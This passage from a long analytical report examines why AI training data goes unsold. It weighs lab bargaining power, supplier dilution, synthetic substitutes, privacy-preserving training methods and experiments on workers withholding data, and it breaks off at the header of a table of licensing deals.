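The assumption that labs hold the stronger bargaining position is reasonable for web text and large archives, and for code and mathematics, where a lab can train on the data and have a program grade the results. It is doubtful for professional judgment and for rare cases that the lab's tests don't cover.

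### Future supply and the most capable models

Labs that exploit their advantage may eventually run short of good data, as He and colleagues warn. Their theory doesn't show this happening, because its basic version assumes that every dataset already exists and that the owner's only cost is handing it over. But if a good dataset cost 50 to create, an owner who sold it for 44 would not make another, even though the lab would have gained by paying her anything up to 100. A bad deal may therefore stop a newspaper from producing next year's reporting, even though its old archive would still exist.

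*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025), a separate paper on people who label data, supports the warning. It uses theory and evidence to argue that exploitative prices drive the best sellers out of the market, which lowers the quality of the data and eventually of the models. It proposes paying sellers according to how much their data contributes. A single lab might still hesitate to pay more, because rivals could also buy from the good suppliers that higher prices kept in business, so labs have a free-rider problem too.

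In the theory, suppliers have more bargaining power when labs are trying to build the most capable models. The theory assumes that a model solves a share *z* of all tasks, where *z* = 1 − (*C* + 1)^(−*b*). Here *C* is the amount of computing the lab buys and *b* is the quality of its data. The closer a model gets to solving every task, the more computing each further improvement takes, and the increase is much steeper with poor data. The table compares ordinary data (*b* = 0.5) with better data (*b* = 1).

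| Share of tasks solved | Computing needed with ordinary data | Computing needed with better data | Computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 9,999 | 99 | 9,900 |

If ordinary data is free, the saving is the most a lab would pay for the better data. This saving rises from 2 to 9,900 as the target rises, which is why He and colleagues call good data a bottleneck at the frontier. They also think labs have a strong reason to aim that high, because in their theory a lab with a small lead in capability can take the whole market from its rival.

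These savings are far larger than a real supplier could claim. The theory assumes the lab trains entirely on one dataset, but real labs mix many, so one archive changes the average quality only slightly. A supplier can also charge for the full saving only if nobody else has comparable data. If another archive is just as good, the lab will pay no more than that archive's price. Scarcity at the frontier makes a type of data valuable, but a supplier gets much of that value only if it is hard to replace.

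### One supplier among millions

One person's data matters less as training sets grow. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (Vincent, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. One person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent if the dataset has ten contributors, but by only a thousandth of a percentage point if it has ten million.

The standard formulas for predicting how models improve with data also support this view. They split a model's error into a part that more data can't remove and a part proportional to *d*^(−*β*), where *d* is the amount of data and researchers estimate *β* from experiments. If *β* is 0.3, removing 1 percent of the data raises the second part of the error by about 0.3 percent, and removing half raises it by about 23 percent. One writer's refusal therefore has almost no effect on the model, although a refusal by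 half of all writers would hurt its performance.

These formulas count every item as equally valuable. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) shows that this is badly wrong for photographs. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das selected training sets of various sizes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and kept the same balance of categories in each. Small, well-chosen sets produced better models than large sets deliberately chosen to be bad, regardless of the amount of computing used. But random sets of the same size performed almost identically to one another. If text behaves similarly, a lab can easily replace a typical supplier but not one whose material is unusually useful. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) draws a related distinction between examples that quickly lose their value as a dataset grows and examples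 that keep it.

Labs have used the dilution argument in court. In the case about pirated books, Meta (2025) argued that any one book contributes a negligible amount to a model, so its value as training data is too small for a licensing market to form. It added that it could have bought used copies or scanned library books, and that the authors would have earned nothing from either.

Yet Meta's staff badly wanted books. One employee called them the "best resources we can think of", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing court documents, reports that adding science, technology and fiction books to Llama's training data improved its performance on a test of yes-or-no questions by 4.5 percent, and that adding fiction alone improved it by 6 percent. The smaller addition oddly helped more, so some of the difference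 may be noise. Still, Meta could believe, without contradiction, that a single book was worthless and that books in general were worth up to $100 million.

An author's bargaining strength therefore depends on how many other authors can bargain alongside her. The judge noted that no organisation existed to license books collectively for AI training, which made it harder for Meta to buy licences and for authors to refuse together. When many websites block AI crawlers, the result is closer to a collective refusal, though most of them decide separately.

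People can also withhold data as a protest. In what Vincent calls a data strike, they delete their data or stop supplying it to make a company's product worse and win concessions. In conscious data contribution, they take their data to a competitor. Users can easily join in by switching off the setting that allows training on their chats, exporting their history and moving to another chatbot. A 2026 campaign called QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants in a boycott of OpenAI.

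A user who switches from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude may put pressure on OpenAI, but Anthropic may gain the data that OpenAI loses. Switching could work well for someone who objects to one company's conduct. It helps much less for a translator who fears she will lose clients to any good model, because she needs all the labs to lack the data.

### Small groups with rare knowledge

Vincent thinks suppliers still have some power despite dilution. As general models move into more fields, labs need data from more specialties, and in some specialties only a few people have that data. Someone who contributes almost nothing to a model's general knowledge could be one of ten experts on a particular task. Withholding such "long-tail data" could have a large effect even if few people take part.

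He expects evaluation data to give small groups even more leverage, at least in the short run. A lab can often train a passable model without a particular specialist's notes, but it still needs someone to judge whether the answers are right, and a hospital may want a doctor's judgment before it buys. A test also stops measuring much once a model has trained on its questions, so labs need new ones, and an expert who dislikes this year's terms can ask for better ones next year.

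The argument is plausible, but Vincent gives no example of a small expert group that has won better terms from a lab this way. Ten experts also face the same problem as the two tax advisers in the earlier example. If one tells the lab everything, the others have little left to withhold. Evaluation may be a partial exception, because where experts disagree, a lab wants several independent opinions, and one willing expert can't replace the rest.

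### What labs can use instead

When an insurer refuses to share its files, a lab can hire the insurer's former staff. It can also produce its own data, and each method replaces some human contributions better than others.

*Synthetic data*, which is data that an AI model generates, works best for pretraining when mixed with human text. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to compare types of training data for their 2025 paper *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same level of error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text by itself gave no such advantage, and models trained only on AI-written textbooks did notably worse in many subjects. Rephrasing helps a lab get more out of text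 it already has, but it can't reveal how an insurer settles disputed claims if nobody has written that down.

AI-written material can replace experts' writing for some purposes. Patel and colleagues compared text collections using worked solutions from another language model, and the method worked even though they didn't remove solutions with wrong answers. For fields in which models are not yet competent, such as drug discovery, they suggest that experts write the solutions with help from AI.

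Labs need human data least where a program can check the answer. In 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, without human reasoning to imitate. During this training, its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, on thousands of readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had also learned language from ordinary pretraining text, so the method reduced only the need for human examples of reasoning.

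A second AI model can often grade answers that no program can check. OpenAI tested this in 2025 with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for evaluating chatbots. OpenAI had 262 physicians write the grading criteria, then had a model apply them. The model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. OpenAI still needed physicians to decide what a good answer should contain, but after that it could grade any number of answers without paying them again. This is probably a bigger threat to contractors who grade answers than to those who write the criteria.

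A simulated workplace can substitute for a company's private records. The 256 consultants, bankers and lawyers who invented firms for Mercor gave a lab realistic files that no real firm had agreed to share. An invented firm contains only the problems its inventors thought of, and the lab still depends on experts to create it. But the lab is now dealing with hundreds of people who are willing to sell instead of one reluctant company.

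Vincent thinks substitutes shift suppliers' leverage to whatever remains scarce, rather than removing it. Substitutes also limit what the holder of scarce data can charge. Suppose a lab could reconstruct how an insurer handles disputes by hiring twenty former claims adjusters for 50 hours each at $200 an hour, for a total of $200,000. The insurer could then charge at most $200,000 for its files, plus the value of whatever the adjusters had forgotten or never saw. That extra value might be close to nothing for routine claims, but it could be most of the price for disputes that only a few senior staff ever handled.

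## The view that data stays unsold because sharing it is unsafe

An insurer may refuse to share its claims files because they contain customers' medical histories and bank details, and it can't control who sees them once a lab has a copy. It may also be unsure whether it has the right to sell them. It may refuse for these reasons without considering how the resulting model would affect its business. People who hold the third view think most missing data is missing for reasons like these. In many cases nobody has bargained over the data, because the holder ruled out sharing it before anyone named a price.

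### Losing control of a copy

A company that sells data gives the buyer a copy, which the buyer can then use for other purposes or pass on. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm (2025) argue that most owners don't sell because every customer becomes a potential competitor in selling the same data. Both work at OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology, so they stand to benefit if this explanation is accepted.

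Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes the same problem. A single purchaser can destroy a seller's monopoly on information, because copying it costs almost nothing. Suppose ten firms would each pay $1 million for a dataset. If the first buyer can resell it, the price will soon fall towards the cost of copying. The owner would therefore want close to $10 million from the first buyer, who will pay only $1 million, so the owner keeps the data. A licence that bans resale helps only if the owner can detect a breach.

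OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) describes a further difficulty with training, which it calls use bundling. A hospital might want its records to help doctors diagnose rare diseases but not to help insurers set premiums. Once a lab has trained on the records, they can influence any answer the model gives, so the hospital has to support every use or none. The lab can't easily undo this, because training blends all its sources into the same set of numbers. OpenMined compares this to addition, where someone who sees only the total 7 can't tell whether it came from 1 and 6 or 2 and 5.

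This argument is strongest for secret data. A newspaper's articles are already public, so it has less to lose from another copy, which may help explain why publishers license their archives. Trask and Strahm also mention that Google, Meta and Apple tend not to sell the data they collect. But they say the companies want to keep it from possible competitors, which supports the competition view at least as well as Trask and Strahm's.

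### Judging data without seeing it

The verification paradox can prevent a sale even if the owner would accept a fair price. A lab can't rely on the owner's description, because the owner gains by exaggerating, so the lab asks to see the data. The owner refuses, because a lab that had seen everything would have a copy and no longer need to pay.

Arrow also identified this paradox: the value of information to a buyer "is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it for nothing. He added that the problem would disappear if the seller could keep enforceable rights over the information's use. Copyright gives a novelist some of that protection, but it doesn't cover the facts in an insurer's files.

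Sellers usually compromise by offering a sample. *Try Before You Buy* (2020) surveyed 75 data marketplaces and found that in almost all of them, buyers had to decide from a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. A sample also reveals little about how well datasets work together, and a buyer choosing among 20 has more than a million possible combinations. Even if labs can measure quality cheaply, as the rival view holds, an owner must first let them run the test.

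A human buyer can't "unknow" what she has inspected, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) puts it, but a computer program can. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses this to design a safe inspection. Suppose a dataset is worth $100,000 to a lab, and its owner can earn $40,000 from it alone. Without protection, the lab would take whatever the owner revealed and pay nothing, so the owner keeps the data private and earns $40,000. With the proposed protection, each side instructs an AI agent, and both agents run inside sealed hardware that even the computer's operator can't read. The seller's agent shows the data, and the buyer's agent assesses it and makes an offer. If both accept, the hardware releases the data and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything. If the two sides split the $60,000 gain equally, the owner gets $70,000 and the lab gains $30,000.

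The hardware is not perfectly secure, so the scheme fully protects data only up to a certain value. If a dishonest hardware provider had a 50 percent chance of being caught and would then pay a $10 million penalty, it would gain by stealing any dataset worth more than $10 million. Dividing the data among several providers, who would have to collude to steal it, raises the limit. Even perfect hardware would solve only the inspection problem, because a lab that buys the data still receives a copy, and the owner then loses control of it.

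### Legal obstacles

Some holders can't sell their data without breaking the law or a promise. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lists American health privacy law, European data protection law, rules that keep data within a country, and intellectual property among the reasons that hospitals and financial firms can't share records. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so a law firm generally can't sell client files without their consent. A file may also contain secrets belonging to the client's business partners, who aren't the firm's clients.

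It is often unclear who owns the data, a problem Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call legal opacity. A buyer can't tell by looking at a dataset whether the seller has the necessary licences, copyright and consent, and may still be unsure after investigating. Meta, for example, found that publishers generally lacked the right to license their authors' books for training. A lab that buys from the wrong party could still be sued by the data's owner.

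Money can overcome some of these obstacles. A hospital can remove identifying details from its records, and a law firm can offer its clients part of the fee in return for consent. The law then makes the data more expensive but doesn't prevent its sale. Cost can also keep data out of use even when nobody objects to sharing it. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists cost, privacy and regulation as reasons that many fields of biomedicine have no large central datasets. Medical records, for example, are scattered across many health systems.

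### Using data without handing it over

OpenMined proposes *attribution-based control*, in which data owners decide which of a model's answers their data may support, and users decide which sources to rely on. This requires computing on data without copying it and keeping each source's contribution separate.

The best-known way to avoid copying is *federated learning*. A coordinator sends the current model to each data owner, who trains it on her own computers and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out the new version for another round. The raw data never leaves the owner's computers, but the changes can reveal something about it. Owners can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the model. The noise can make the model less accurate. In one test OpenMined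 cites, it cut a small model's accuracy at reading handwritten digits from 98.3 to 90 percent, though another method reduced it by less than one percentage point.

Federated learning alone doesn't give owners control over the finished model, because averaging blends their contributions. One way to keep them separate is to store each owner's documents in a database that the model searches when answering a question. An owner can then refuse particular requests or withdraw her documents. Another is to give each owner a removable part of the model.

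Shi and colleagues built a model of the second kind, called FlexOlmo. Each data owner receives a copy of a public model, freezes it, and trains a new module alongside it. A router chooses which modules process each piece of text. A version with separate modules for mathematics, code and educational text scored an average of 47.8 on 24 tasks. The public model alone scored 36.9, and a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing, scored 51.5. Separate training therefore achieved about three-quarters of the gain from training on the combined data. In a larger version, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

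These results are encouraging, but the largest FlexOlmo model had only 37 billion parameters, and the "closed" datasets were stand-ins that the researchers already had, such as old Reddit posts. The data was not completely safe either. Given the opening words of mathematics documents from the training data, the model reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that had never seen them. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data. *MetaMoE* (2026) found that FlexOlmo's router also leaks information, because it exposes a numerical summary of each owner's private text.

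Contributions are harder to keep separate in post-training, where labs use much of the data they get from businesses and experts. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing the shared parts of the model at this stage, as FlexOlmo does, made the modules much worse. They instead let the shared parts change and then averaged them across modules. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. But averaging blends the sources, so removing one owner's module would probably leave behind some of what the model learned from that owner's data. The router also needed sample data from every field. These limits matter less for their purpose, which was to make models cheaper to update.

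Drug companies have gone further by training a shared model on secret data. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used federated learning to improve OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, a page by Apheris, which runs the project. They trained it on 20,167 private structures, none of which left its owner's computers. On 1,056 structures kept aside for testing, the share of drug-like molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 percent, Apheris reports. The shared model also beat every model trained on one company's data alone.

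This is good evidence that computing on data in place can work commercially for a specialised model. It doesn't show that thousands of owners could jointly train a frontier model, or that each owner could control which answers their data supports. OpenMined itself says researchers still need to test whether a model can separate general knowledge from source-specific knowledge, divide the source-specific knowledge by owner, and combine the parts efficiently. Trask and Strahm are more confident, and compare the extra computing that privacy technology needs to that of ordinary web encryption. The comparison may be fair for sealed hardware, but computing directly on encrypted data, which they also recommend, has typically been far slower than ordinary computing.

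### How much data is locked away

Supporters of this view often say that labs could gain access to a million times more data, but the estimates behind such claims measure very different things.

| Source | What it counts | Size relative to large training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trask and Strahm | All digitised data, about 180 zettabytes | About a billion times |
| Oderinwale and Kazlauskas | All "available data" | More than 10,000 times |
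| OpenMined | One year of human writing, about 55 quadrillion tokens | About 3,500 times |

A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and a token is a word or part of a word. At OpenMined's rate of about five bytes per token, a year of human writing would take up about 1/650,000 of the 180 zettabytes. Most of the rest is presumably video, machine readings and duplicates, although neither Trask and Strahm nor OpenMined gives a breakdown. OpenMined also gives conflicting figures for text, saying that people produce 1,850 trillion tokens a day in emails and instant messages alone, but only 150 trillion a day in total.

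Even an accurate count of the data would be a poor measure of its usefulness. Much human writing consists of private messages, and messages about dinner plans would teach a model very little about insurance, however many there were. Trask and Strahm reasonably reply that company records are often better than web text, because businesses check the data they rely on. The drug companies' 20,167 structures are a tiny collection by comparison, but they greatly improved a model that needed exactly that kind of data. It would be more useful to know which abilities models lack because they haven't been trained on private records than to know how many zettabytes those records fill.

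### Safe sharing with a competitor

If owners withhold data mainly because they fear losing control of it, a safe way to share it should make them willing to supply even a lab that might compete with them. If they mainly fear the competition, they will still refuse, or ask for enough money to cover the lost business.

Suppose a lab would pay an insurer up to $6 million for its files, and the insurer expects sharing them to cost it $8 million through leaks and misuse and $3 million through competition from the model. The insurer would need at least $11 million, so there is no deal. Perfect protection would remove the $8 million cost, and any price between $3 million and $6 million would then be acceptable to both. But if leaks and misuse cost $3 million and competition cost $8 million, the insurer would still want at least $8 million after the lab had solved every security problem, which is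 more than the lab would pay.

The drug companies' project can't show which obstacle matters more, because it removed both. The data stayed with its owners, and the participating companies own the resulting model. An article in *Nature*, quoted by Human Progress, said there were no plans to make the consortium's model available to outsiders. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies fund open models to avoid depending on Google. The project shows that direct rivals will train a model together when each keeps its data private and they all get the model. A better test would offer the same companies the same protection but let an outside lab own the model and sell it to anyone.

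Attribution-based control could also ease data owners' fear of competition. A newspaper might let a model use its archive to answer questions about history but not to summarize today's news. OpenMined predicts that most owners would agree to at least some uses, which could be true even if competition is their main concern. But they would probably refuse the uses that threaten their business most, and those may be the uses a lab would pay most for.

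OpenMined's own examples include Hollywood writers who went on strike and refused to contribute their work to AI, partly because they feared being replaced. Stronger encryption would not have reassured them. The safety explanation is more convincing for hospitals, which have strict duties to patients and may expect a medical model to help their doctors more than compete with them. A law firm has both client secrets to protect and fees to lose, so better protection alone might not persuade it to share its data.

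## Do people share less once they know their data trains AI?

Publishers and insurers know what a lab wants their data for, but many individual workers don't know that records of their work can train an AI, and they may behave differently once they find out. Three research teams have studied this, one with paid survey respondents, one with office professionals and one with photographers. In every study, people supplied less when AI was involved, by between about 3 percent and nearly 40 percent.

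### Survey takers and a $10 bonus

Cullen and colleagues, whose two-period model predicts that informed workers will hide what they know, tested this prediction in an experiment. The participants were full-time American workers who earn extra money by answering surveys on the website Prolific. Each watched one of two versions of a two-minute animated video about AI at work. Both versions described AI that helps with customer service, files expense reports and makes slides, and both warned that AI may be able to do some of the viewer's job. Only one explained that AI learns these skills from recordings of workers. Since both groups heard that AI might compete with them, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of learning how AI gets its skills.

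The informative video is also more personal, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the information. The video tells viewers that an AI can keep using their expertise "even after you leave your job", and that the AI's owner can share that expertise with anyone. Some viewers may have reacted to the tone as much as to the facts.

The results differ greatly between two versions of the paper. For the 2025 draft, the economists recruited 1,039 people and asked whether they would let their answers to that day's survey be used to train an AI. They offered no money for permission. In the uninformed group, 94.9 percent agreed. The rate in the informed group was 2.9 percentage points lower, a difference that might be due to chance.

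The effect was much larger in the 2026 version. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 971 participants were offered a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had seen the informative video, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Informed participants were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay. With about 485 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six points, so the 16-point gap is solid evidence that the video increased refusals.

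One likely reason for the bigger effect is that the economists changed the video. The 2026 version explained that survey answers could train an AI too. The 2025 version mentioned phone calls, screen recordings and slides but not surveys, so viewers had to work this out for themselves.

The 2025 question also contained much of the information that the video was supposed to provide. Before asking for permission, the economists told both groups about a plan to build an AI that answers surveys as real people would, so even the "uninformed" participants knew what their answers were for when they decided.

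The two versions also asked for different data, which may explain why the uninformed groups behaved so differently. In 2025, only about 5 percent of the uninformed group refused to give away that day's answers, but in 2026, 25 percent refused to sell their past data. Neither group had seen the informative video, so it can't have caused the difference. People may think of older answers as more private, or the offer of money may have made them wonder what the data was worth.

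Turning down $10 is better evidence than saying what one might do. Uninformed participants in the 2025 draft wanted about $49 on average for a 100-minute survey, so $10 was worth roughly 20 minutes of work, and they had already produced the data. If the video made nobody more willing to sell, it dissuaded about a fifth of the people who would otherwise have sold (16 of every 75). Some of them might have accepted $20, though, and that would matter more to a buyer than the refusals at $10.

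In the 2025 draft, the economists asked participants what they would charge for the 100-minute survey, whose answers would train an AI to imitate them. The uninformed group asked for $49, and the informed group asked for about $13 more. The economists also told about half of the participants that the buyer might use someone else's data if their price was too high. In this warned group, the uninformed asked for about $37 and the informed for only $4 more. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, so this is only a hint. It fits the view that labs hold the stronger bargaining position, since knowing what their data was for seemed to raise people's prices less when they had been warned that the buyer could replace them.

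### What workers would keep from an employer

The 2025 draft also reports participants' answers about their main jobs. The first five rows of the table show how many were unwilling to give their employer something. The last three show how many expected to work differently if their employer monitored them.

| Response | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Would not record a demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
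| Would not document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Would not take part in more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Would not share work-related messages from personal accounts | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Would not share work-related prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Would do worse work if monitored | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | 22.9% |

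All eight figures are higher in the informed group. The average refusal rate across the first five questions rose from about 13 to 17 percent, which is unlikely to be chance. Of the individual gaps, only the one for documentation is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. People were also only saying what they intended to do, just after watching a video that made one answer look more sensible than the other. Even so, no more than a quarter of the informed group refused any single request.

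Workers who had learned about AI training were more likely to say they would avoid monitored systems, but hardly more likely to say they would do worse work. If they answered honestly, learning about AI training leads people to withhold data rather than degrade it. But people may not like to admit, even in an anonymous survey, that they would do a bad job on purpose.

More than 80 percent of participants said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their company had not written down, so workers have knowledge to withhold. It is less clear how easily they could hide it, because a worker who leaves details out of a manual can't easily stop software from recording her screen. Participants believed they had a good deal of control over what their employers could see, but Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75 percent of American firms collected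 data on workers through monitoring, and 90 percent of those firms gave workers no way to opt out.

The participants were not typical American workers, as 72 percent of them managed someone and 34 percent were in a union. Beforehand, only about 9 percent correctly answered all three questions about the role of human data in AI training. On a similar quiz after the video, the informed group averaged about 1.6 correct answers out of three, against 1.0 for the uninformed. Since even the informed group had only a partial understanding, people who understood the matter fully might hold back more.

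### Sharing with people and sharing with AI

A worker who won't share her knowledge with an AI may not want to share it with anyone. To account for this, Song and colleagues asked some professionals to share their knowledge with AI systems and others to share it with people.

The study paid 61 full-time professionals in human resources, sales, marketing and management $10 each for about an hour. Each handled a realistic problem from their own field. In the human resources task, for instance, an employee complained privately about a manager and asked the participant not to file or disclose the complaint. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then discussed it with two coworkers played by a language model. The model turned all of this into a list of reusable lessons, which participants could correct.

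Participants then imagined that their company wanted to add the material to a shared library. The researchers told half of them that human professionals would use the library, and the other half that AI systems would. Of those told that humans would use it, 30 of 31 (97 percent) agreed to share at least something, compared with 23 of 30 (77 percent) of those told that AI systems would.

This difference is barely statistically significant. If one more person in the first group had refused, it would have failed the usual test. Participants also decided whether to contribute to a second library, which the researchers described as real, and the results were similar. That makes it less likely that people were merely playing along with an imaginary scenario, but the same 61 people made both decisions, so the sample is no larger.

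Participants who agreed to share could choose which material to release. Of the 23 who agreed to AI reuse, 20 (87 percent) shared their proposed solution, 20 (87 percent) shared their written reasoning, and 15 (65 percent) shared their conversations. The rates were similar among people sharing with other humans, at 87, 90 and 63 percent. The lower rate for conversations in the AI group could also be due to chance. Participants in both groups explained that conversations were too personal or too easy to misread out of context, and one described them as "more unpredictable and less controlled". AI reuse seems to have had more effect on whether people shared at all than on which material they released, although a study this small could easily miss a difference in the material.

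Missing conversations could still matter to a lab, whatever the reason for withholding them. The researchers designed the simulated coworkers' questions to draw out practical knowledge that participants had left out of their written answers.

Fear of replacement explains only part of the reluctance. Five of the 30 people in the AI group raised it without prompting, compared with one of 31 in the other group. When asked whether sharing would reduce the influence their expertise gave them, the AI group gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for the other group. Since 4 is the midpoint, the AI group sounds more unsure than alarmed. The most common worry in both groups was that someone would apply their advice in the wrong situation.

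The two groups also gave different reasons for sharing. Sixteen people in the human group mentioned benefits to others, compared with only eight in the AI group. Some professionals may have refused because sharing with an AI lacked the pleasure of helping a colleague, rather than because they feared being replaced. If so, promising that the AI would never replace them would persuade only some of those who refused.

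In the experiment, AI systems would have reused the lessons as written instructions rather than trained on them. A company can delete written instructions if a worker changes her mind, but removing what a model has learned in training is much harder. Professionals who understood this difference might have been more reluctant to let an AI train on their work.

### Photographers whose pictures entered an AI dataset

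The third study followed what people did over time outside an experiment. Unsplash, a website where photographers post pictures that anyone can use for free, released 25,000 of these pictures as a dataset for AI in the summer of 2020. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. The latest version, from May 2025, is titled *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*.

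In that version, photographers whose work was in the dataset uploaded 37 to 38 percent fewer new pictures afterwards, but the share who closed their accounts rose by less than one percentage point. They were less likely to delete pictures that were in the dataset than other pictures. Deleting the dataset pictures would have achieved little, because anyone could already have downloaded a copy. The photographers therefore reacted almost entirely by uploading less new work, the only part of the supply they still controlled.

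Professional photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs. This fits the view that suppliers withhold work when they have something to lose, since professionals sell their pictures and amateurs mostly don't. It is also a problem for anyone collecting data, because the people whose work is probably best would withhold the most.

The new pictures also became less varied and less novel, mainly because the mix of people uploading changed, and less because individual photographers changed what they shot. If the only person who photographs deep-sea fish stops posting, the site gets no new pictures of them, even if everyone else carries on as before. Counting the lost uploads can therefore understate the harm, because the dataset's coverage (how fully it represents the cases a model will have to handle) can shrink too.

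Photographers seem to have become less willing to post on Unsplash in particular, rather than taking fewer pictures because the pandemic kept many people at home in 2020. The pandemic affected both groups, and Peukert and colleagues found no change in posting on the Instagram accounts of 1,084 photographers. There is also no sign that the photographers moved the missing pictures to Instagram, although a sample of this size could miss a modest increase.

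The photographers' reasons for holding back are less clear. No public tool in 2020 could produce a convincing photograph from a written description, so they had less reason to fear competition from AI than they do now. They may have objected to the release on principle, or resented a company giving away their work for a purpose they hadn't expected. Hart and Moore's theory of shading allows for this kind of resentment, but here it would have led people to withhold their work rather than lower its quality.

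Photographers who stopped posting also had unusually little to lose. They gave up some exposure but no fee, since Unsplash did not pay for downloads. Someone who earns a living from a data vendor would give up much more. Unsplash also didn't choose the pictures at random. If it tended to pick especially active photographers, some of them would probably have slowed down anyway.

### From these groups to expert contractors

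None of the three studies included experts whom a frontier lab was paying to train its models. This is a serious gap, because these contractors should be less likely to hold back than the people studied. They knew what the job was for when they applied, so they don't need a video to tell them where AI gets its skills, and the professionals who object most strongly presumably never applied. They are also paid far more than a one-off $10 bonus.

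Believing that AI will replace jobs doesn't always stop people from training it. In a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own. These workers could still have been doing the work badly, and the three studies offer little evidence on that. They measured whether people shared and how much they produced, and their only evidence on deliberately poor work is one question about what employees would do if their employer monitored them.

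Refusals by other professionals may not be a problem for a lab either. If 41 percent of lawyers would never train an AI, a lab that needs a thousand can hire them from the other 59 percent. The lab would have a problem if the best lawyers refused, and the Unsplash professionals give some reason to worry about that. In a field of 50 specialists, the same refusal rate would leave about 30, plenty to write a rubric, but the 20 who refused might include the only two who had handled a particular kind of case.

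The findings apply more directly to ordinary employees, who never chose to train an AI and may not know they are doing so. If a company sells recordings of its staff at work, they might write less down once they hear about the sale. Song and colleagues mention a backlash among Meta's employees when the company began collecting their activity for AI training, although employees can complain without withholding anything. Employees might be more willing to contribute if they are credited for it. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) are testing this at a large consulting firm.

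Suppose everyone who supplied a certain kind of data learned what it was for, and a fifth of them stopped, as in the $10 test. By a rough calculation using the standard formula relating data to error, with *β* at 0.3 as in the earlier example, losing a fifth of the data would add about 7 percent to the part of a model's error that more data can reduce. A loss of 38 percent, like the fall in uploads on Unsplash, would add about 15 percent. A lab could probably make up for either loss by buying more data from people who are still willing. The loss would matter more if professionals held back the most, as they did on Unsplash.

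## What licensing deals sell and what they leave out

A photographer on Unsplash could keep uploading or stop. A large publisher can also negotiate which articles a lab gets, how long it may use them, and whether it may train on them or only show them to users. Licensing deals are therefore a good place to look for selective disclosure. Companies made these deals with millions of dollars at stake, compared with $10 in the experiments. But a company may leave something out for other reasons, and most contracts are secret.

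### Two surveys of deals

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 deals, using announcements, company filings and press reports, and described 24 major ones in detail. Large archives usually sell for a fixed fee over a limited period, while books, songs and videos often sell by the piece. Independent music costs between €0.30 and €2 a track, and video costs $1 to $4 a minute. Seven of the 24 major deals paid the original creators. One was with *Le Monde*, whose journalists get 25 percent of the revenue. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit that share to union pressure. The count of seven in 24 is a rough guide, because the 24 include Salesforce's takeover of a software company and the sale of a 49 percent stake in Scale AI.

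*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly known deals, only six of which mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. For 57 of the deals, no price is public. Fifteen of the others total $677.3 million, including $250 million from News Corp's deal with OpenAI. That total combines five years of News Corp's payments with one year of Reddit's, so it measures neither annual spending nor the full value of the contracts.

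The surveys disagree on some details. Jia and colleagues don't count *Le Monde* among the six and list the price of the New York Times' deal with Amazon as undisclosed, while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put it at $20–25 million a year. Six is therefore probably an undercount. Jia and colleagues also warn that their list leans towards large, American, English-language agreements.

News is the most common type of data in the listed deals, with 26, followed by images, academic work and users' posts. The list includes no bank or insurer selling its internal files. Such companies may be refusing to sell because they fear competition or leaks, or they may be selling in secret.

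### Five deals with known terms

| Deal | Price | Length | Exclusive? | Permitted use | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
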